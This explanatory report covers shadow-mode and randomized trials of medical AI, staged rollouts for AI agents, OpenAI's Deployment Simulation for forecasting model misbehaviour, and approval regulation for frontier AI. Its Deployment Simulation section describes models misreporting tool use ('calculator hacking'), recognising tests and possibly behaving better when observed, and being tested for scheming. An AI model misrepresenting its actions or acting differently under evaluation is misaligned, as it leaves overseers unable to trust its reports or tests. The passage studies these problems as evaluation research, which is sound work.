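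The problem matters most for hospitals with few resources. A model that depends on test orders may perform poorly where staff order fewer tests or order them later, and those places may most need an early warning.

### What a randomized trial adds

A randomized trial compares patients whose clinicians have the AI with similar patients whose clinicians do not. The result therefore reflects how clinicians respond to the AI, whether well or badly.

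*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

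Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening had missed them and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sánchez gives the detection rate with AI as 6.4 per 1,000 women, and the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000. Together they give the sensitivity:

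6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

The trial mainly tested whether using the AI led to more missed cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly. This is evidence against a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that they became rarer. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

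A silent trial could have shown which cancers received a score of 10, but not how carefully a radiologist working alone reads a mammogram after seeing the software's low score.

Sánchez notes that even this trial's endpoints did not include breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Detecting a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity just as much as detecting a dangerous one.

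Randomized trials are also slow. The Swedish trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and these results appeared in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

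A clinic that wants to upgrade could run the new version silently beside the old one. That would show whether the two versions send similar numbers of mammograms to a second radiologist, and whether those mammograms include the same cancers. The comparison would help the clinic judge whether the evidence from the randomized trial still applies, but it would not replace that evidence.

### Which tools need a randomized trial

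Few AI devices have evidence of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 to registered trials. In 28 of those trials the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, and in three it was a process measure, such as efficiency. Only three tested clinical effectiveness, meaning outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

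This definition is strict and does not count a gain in sensitivity. Three is also probably an undercount. The researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's device summaries, and a summary written at authorization is unlikely to mention a trial that began later. Still, even 30 would be only about 2% of the devices.

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a new trial in patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers pay for authorized devices whether or not they improve outcomes, so a company has little to gain from an expensive trial, and its software may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

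Some tools can reasonably do without a trial. The FDA already matches its requirements to a tool's risk. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the agency does not expect makers of some low-risk software, such as weight logs and medication reminders, to apply for review. A trial of such a tool could also be impractically large. Suppose a reminder app lowered the rate of a complication from 2% to 1.8%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

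Recalls of AI devices are a reason for caution, but they are a better argument for silent trials than for randomized ones. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 authorized AI devices, 60 of which had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. A silent trial can catch many such faults at much lower cost than a randomized trial.

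It can be hard to tell which tools are low-risk. When software reorders a queue of X-rays, a radiologist still reads every one. But moving 22% of them up the queue makes other patients wait longer, and some of those patients may have a cancer that the software missed.

A hospital has a good case for skipping a randomized trial of an AI tool if staff or patients would quickly notice the tool's mistakes and could easily undo them, and if the hospital can directly measure the promised benefit, such as time saved. It should still run a silent trial and a small live trial. The case for skipping the randomized trial is much weaker if the tool affects who gets a test or treatment, or replaces a second reader.

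For those tools, a hospital group can randomize the order in which its sites start using the AI, so that every site eventually gets it and the later ones serve as a comparison. Sánchez describes such a trial at four stroke centres, where software checked brain scans for blocked arteries and alerted the team through a group message. Among 243 treated patients, the software shortened the time to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

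## Shadow mode as a step in deploying other AI systems

Outside medicine, shadow mode usually comes between offline tests and a limited live release. Researchers and software companies recommend this order for network controllers, robots and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out multi-step tasks. Shadow mode is less informative for agents than for hospital models, because blocking an agent's action also hides what would have happened next.

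### From shadow mode to full use

The usual sequence has four steps:

1. Offline tests: the team runs the new system on saved cases and in simulations.
2. Shadow mode: the system runs silently on live inputs while the existing system or staff do the work.
3. Canary release: the system handles a small share of real cases, and the team can quickly switch it off.
4. Full use: the system handles every case, and the team monitors it and can roll back to the old version.

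In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend this sequence for agents. In shadow mode, the agent works on real inputs, but the team blocks its side effects, such as sending a message or editing a record. The team can then see how often real inputs differ from the test cases and whether the agent leaks private data. The logs also supply realistic cases for testing later versions. However, in the survey's table of release gates, either shadow mode or a small live release satisfies the last gate, so a team could follow the table and skip shadow mode.

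*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and reward, treats shadow mode as essential for software that controls communication networks. The new controller proposes how to route the traffic, the existing controller's choice takes effect, and the team compares the two:

shadow risk = predicted cost of the new controller's action − predicted cost of the existing controller's action

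A positive score means the new controller's action looks riskier. The textbook advises keeping the controller in shadow mode until the score is stable across different traffic loads and link failures. But the network never carries out the new controller's action, so nobody can check its predicted cost.

How much caution a team needs depends on what the agent can change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a canary release may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarizes. The paper suggests shadow mode or a person's approval of each action for an agent that edits records.

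Most of this is advice rather than evidence. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar sequence on a simulated robot that handles objects, over six rounds of software upgrades. When new versions went straight into use, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the full sequence, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that sandbox tests had missed. Rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where a new version drifted after activation, so teams can't count on it to undo every bad release. The experiment doesn't show how much of the safety came from shadow mode, and its "live" inputs were also simulated.

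### Which proposals include shadow mode

The term "shadow" does not always mean the same thing. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows on its code-hosting platform, describes four steps: report-only mode, staged mode, shadow evaluation and production writes. Staged mode, in which people review a preview of the changes the workflow would make, is close to a hospital's silent trial.

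GitHub's shadow evaluation goes further by letting the workflow edit real objects, usually in a separate repository that the team can discard later. This doesn't meet the clinical definition because the outputs take effect. A similar test in a hospital would let a model enter orders in a duplicate of the records system. This kind of test can find faults that a preview cannot, such as missing permissions or two runs creating the same entry.

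The guide also has advice that would suit any silent trial. Teams should save each prediction when the workflow makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs later. They should also record who made each correction, because an automated edit may not be good evidence of the right answer.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, makes shadow mode optional. It lists "silent shadow trials" alongside clinical pilots and staged rollouts as ways to test a generative AI product before broad release.

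Other proposals use a similar sequence without shadow mode. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes moving agents through replay, a sandbox, a canary release and independent review before wider release. For agents that manage computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends replaying past incidents before a canary release. During replay, the agent's queries return real data, but its actions are simulated.

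### When an agent leaves the logged path

A hospital model's hidden predictions do not change its later inputs, but an agent's next step depends on the result of its last one.

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. The existing system asks for the order number, and the customer sends it. A new agent in shadow mode would have issued a refund instead. The log now contains an order number that the new agent never asked for, but it doesn't show what would have happened after the refund.

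The longer the task, the more likely this becomes. Suppose the new agent departs from the logged path with a probability of 5% at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that the log still fits its own path after 20 steps is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a task of 200 steps, a departure rate of only 0.5% gives about the same result. Real departures are not independent, and some make no difference, such as reading two files in the opposite order. But the team most needs to test the departures, because that is where the new agent differs from the old system.

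Network controllers have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a controller can pass in shadow mode but fail in the canary release, because its actions then change the data it receives. For example, it might keep choosing a cheap link that looks fast only because the existing controller sends little traffic there.

There are three main remedies:

| Remedy | What the team does | Main weakness |
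|---|---|---|
| Score one step | Judges the agent's next action, then returns it to the logged path | Does not show how the agent continues after its own action |
| Simulate the tools | Has a simulator or another language model supply the result of each action | The simulated result may be wrong |
| Copy the environment | Lets the agent act on a separate copy of the files or database | The copy leaves out customers and other outsiders |

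Scoring one step keeps every input real, and it works well when a single action is clearly wrong, such as deleting a customer database. But it can miss an agent that reaches a bad result through several harmless-looking steps. A copied environment is probably the best choice when the whole task happens in software the team controls. Simulated tools can replace things the team cannot copy, such as outside websites, but the team has to check that the tools behave realistically.

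### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates how a new model will behave by having it replay old conversations. The method scores one step for ordinary chats and adds simulated tools for agents.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then counts how often each known kind occurs, and this rate is the forecast. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

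The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about tool use. They registered the forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the outcomes.

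#### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7. The 13 cases cover only disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and they come from three releases. Four are from GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the other nine in retrospect. Three of the usual test's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist content from any of the models. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, Deployment Simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

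The simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation's predictions were closer to the actual rate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but were no better overall. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a team cannot know in advance which categories those will be.

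In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or about 6.7. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

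To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because OpenAI can fix its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

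The difficulty of measuring rare behaviour is a more lasting limit. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handled 100 million messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 500 times a day. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the rates afterwards. This would not help with failures that arise only when a new model gains new abilities or tools.

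#### Whether models recognize the test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge which of its real conversations, replays and answers to standard tests came from a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replays as tests, but at least 98.9% of the answers from every group of standard tests. Signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

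The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment. They found these signs in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

This is good evidence that replays look like real use, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they are not its own. An agent in live shadow mode could have a stronger clue that it is being tested if none of its actions took effect.

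#### Agents and outside auditors

The researchers tested the method on agents by using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Giving GPT-5.5 live tools could have caused the harm they were trying to predict, such as leaked data or damaged files, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

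A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The extra information raised the rate at which it wrongly picked the simulated session from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated session can look real and still be wrong, because the simulator may give a plausible response that the actual tool would not have given. A better sign of the simulator's accuracy is that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. But the original session is most useful to the simulator when the agent follows a similar path, so a newer model that works differently is a harder test.

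Because outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others, so outside auditors who rely on old public chats would learn least about agents.

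#### How it differs from live shadow mode

Deployment Simulation uses conversations that ended before the test began, so it lacks the live cases that a silent trial requires. A team can therefore repeat the test on every new version without touching the live service. But old conversations cannot show how people will use a new feature or what they will ask about next month's news.

In live shadow mode, a new chatbot would write a hidden second reply to each incoming message. The messages would be current, and the new model could run on the real production software, which might remove some of the differences behind OpenAI's largest errors. But users would still be answering the old model's replies, so the new model's conversations would diverge from the log as they do in a replay.

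### Phased approval for frontier AI

Some proposals for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) borrow the phases of drug trials instead of shadow mode. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, emeritus professor Gary Marcus called for a regulator like the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed that the most capable models be "safe before sale".

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) examines how well approval regulation fits frontier AI. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, defines it as a system in which a company must run experiments on its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The experiments could be of any kind, so approval regulation does not require shadow mode.

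He identifies several ways in which frontier AI is a poor fit:

- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular molecule, but developers can cheaply adapt a model into many variants, and a regulator would have to decide which ones need a new review.
- **Responsibility is spread out.** The company that trains a model may differ from the many companies that modify and use it.
- **The harms are less well known.** Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can count the cases. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways in which an advanced model could cause a catastrophe, or reliable probabilities for them.
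- **Development and testing are hard to observe.** A laboratory might not announce a new model, and others could steal or misuse one that it never released.

Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

Carpenter also considers the objection that AI tests need not resemble large drug trials. Developers already search for weaknesses by attacking their own models, much as financial regulators test whether banks could survive a crisis. Relying on such tests would avoid some of the statistical problems. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a company releases a product, so someone would still have to decide which results should block a release.

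The best reply to these problems is that a government can start small and learn. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. In 1938 Congress required review before sale, and in 1962 it required proof of effectiveness. AI regulation could similarly begin with registration and reports of harm, which would help officials learn what to test for. Carpenter expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because fewer institutions have formed around them.

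This is a good argument for trying approval on a limited scale. It is weaker as a defence against catastrophe, since Carpenter acknowledges that the most severe harms could be hard to escape. A government may be unable to undo the harm a bad rule has caused, even after reversing the rule.

Shadow mode could fit into such a system if regulators approved particular uses as well as whole models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the published version of the argument, allows the regulator's veto to apply to any activity that follows the required tests, not just to a sale. A regulator could therefore require an agent that decides insurance claims to run in shadow mode before it may pay or refuse one. The product, the company and the likely errors are fairly easy to identify in this case, and the insurer can compare the agent's decisions with those of its existing staff. A general-purpose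 model has no single intended setting in which to run such a test.
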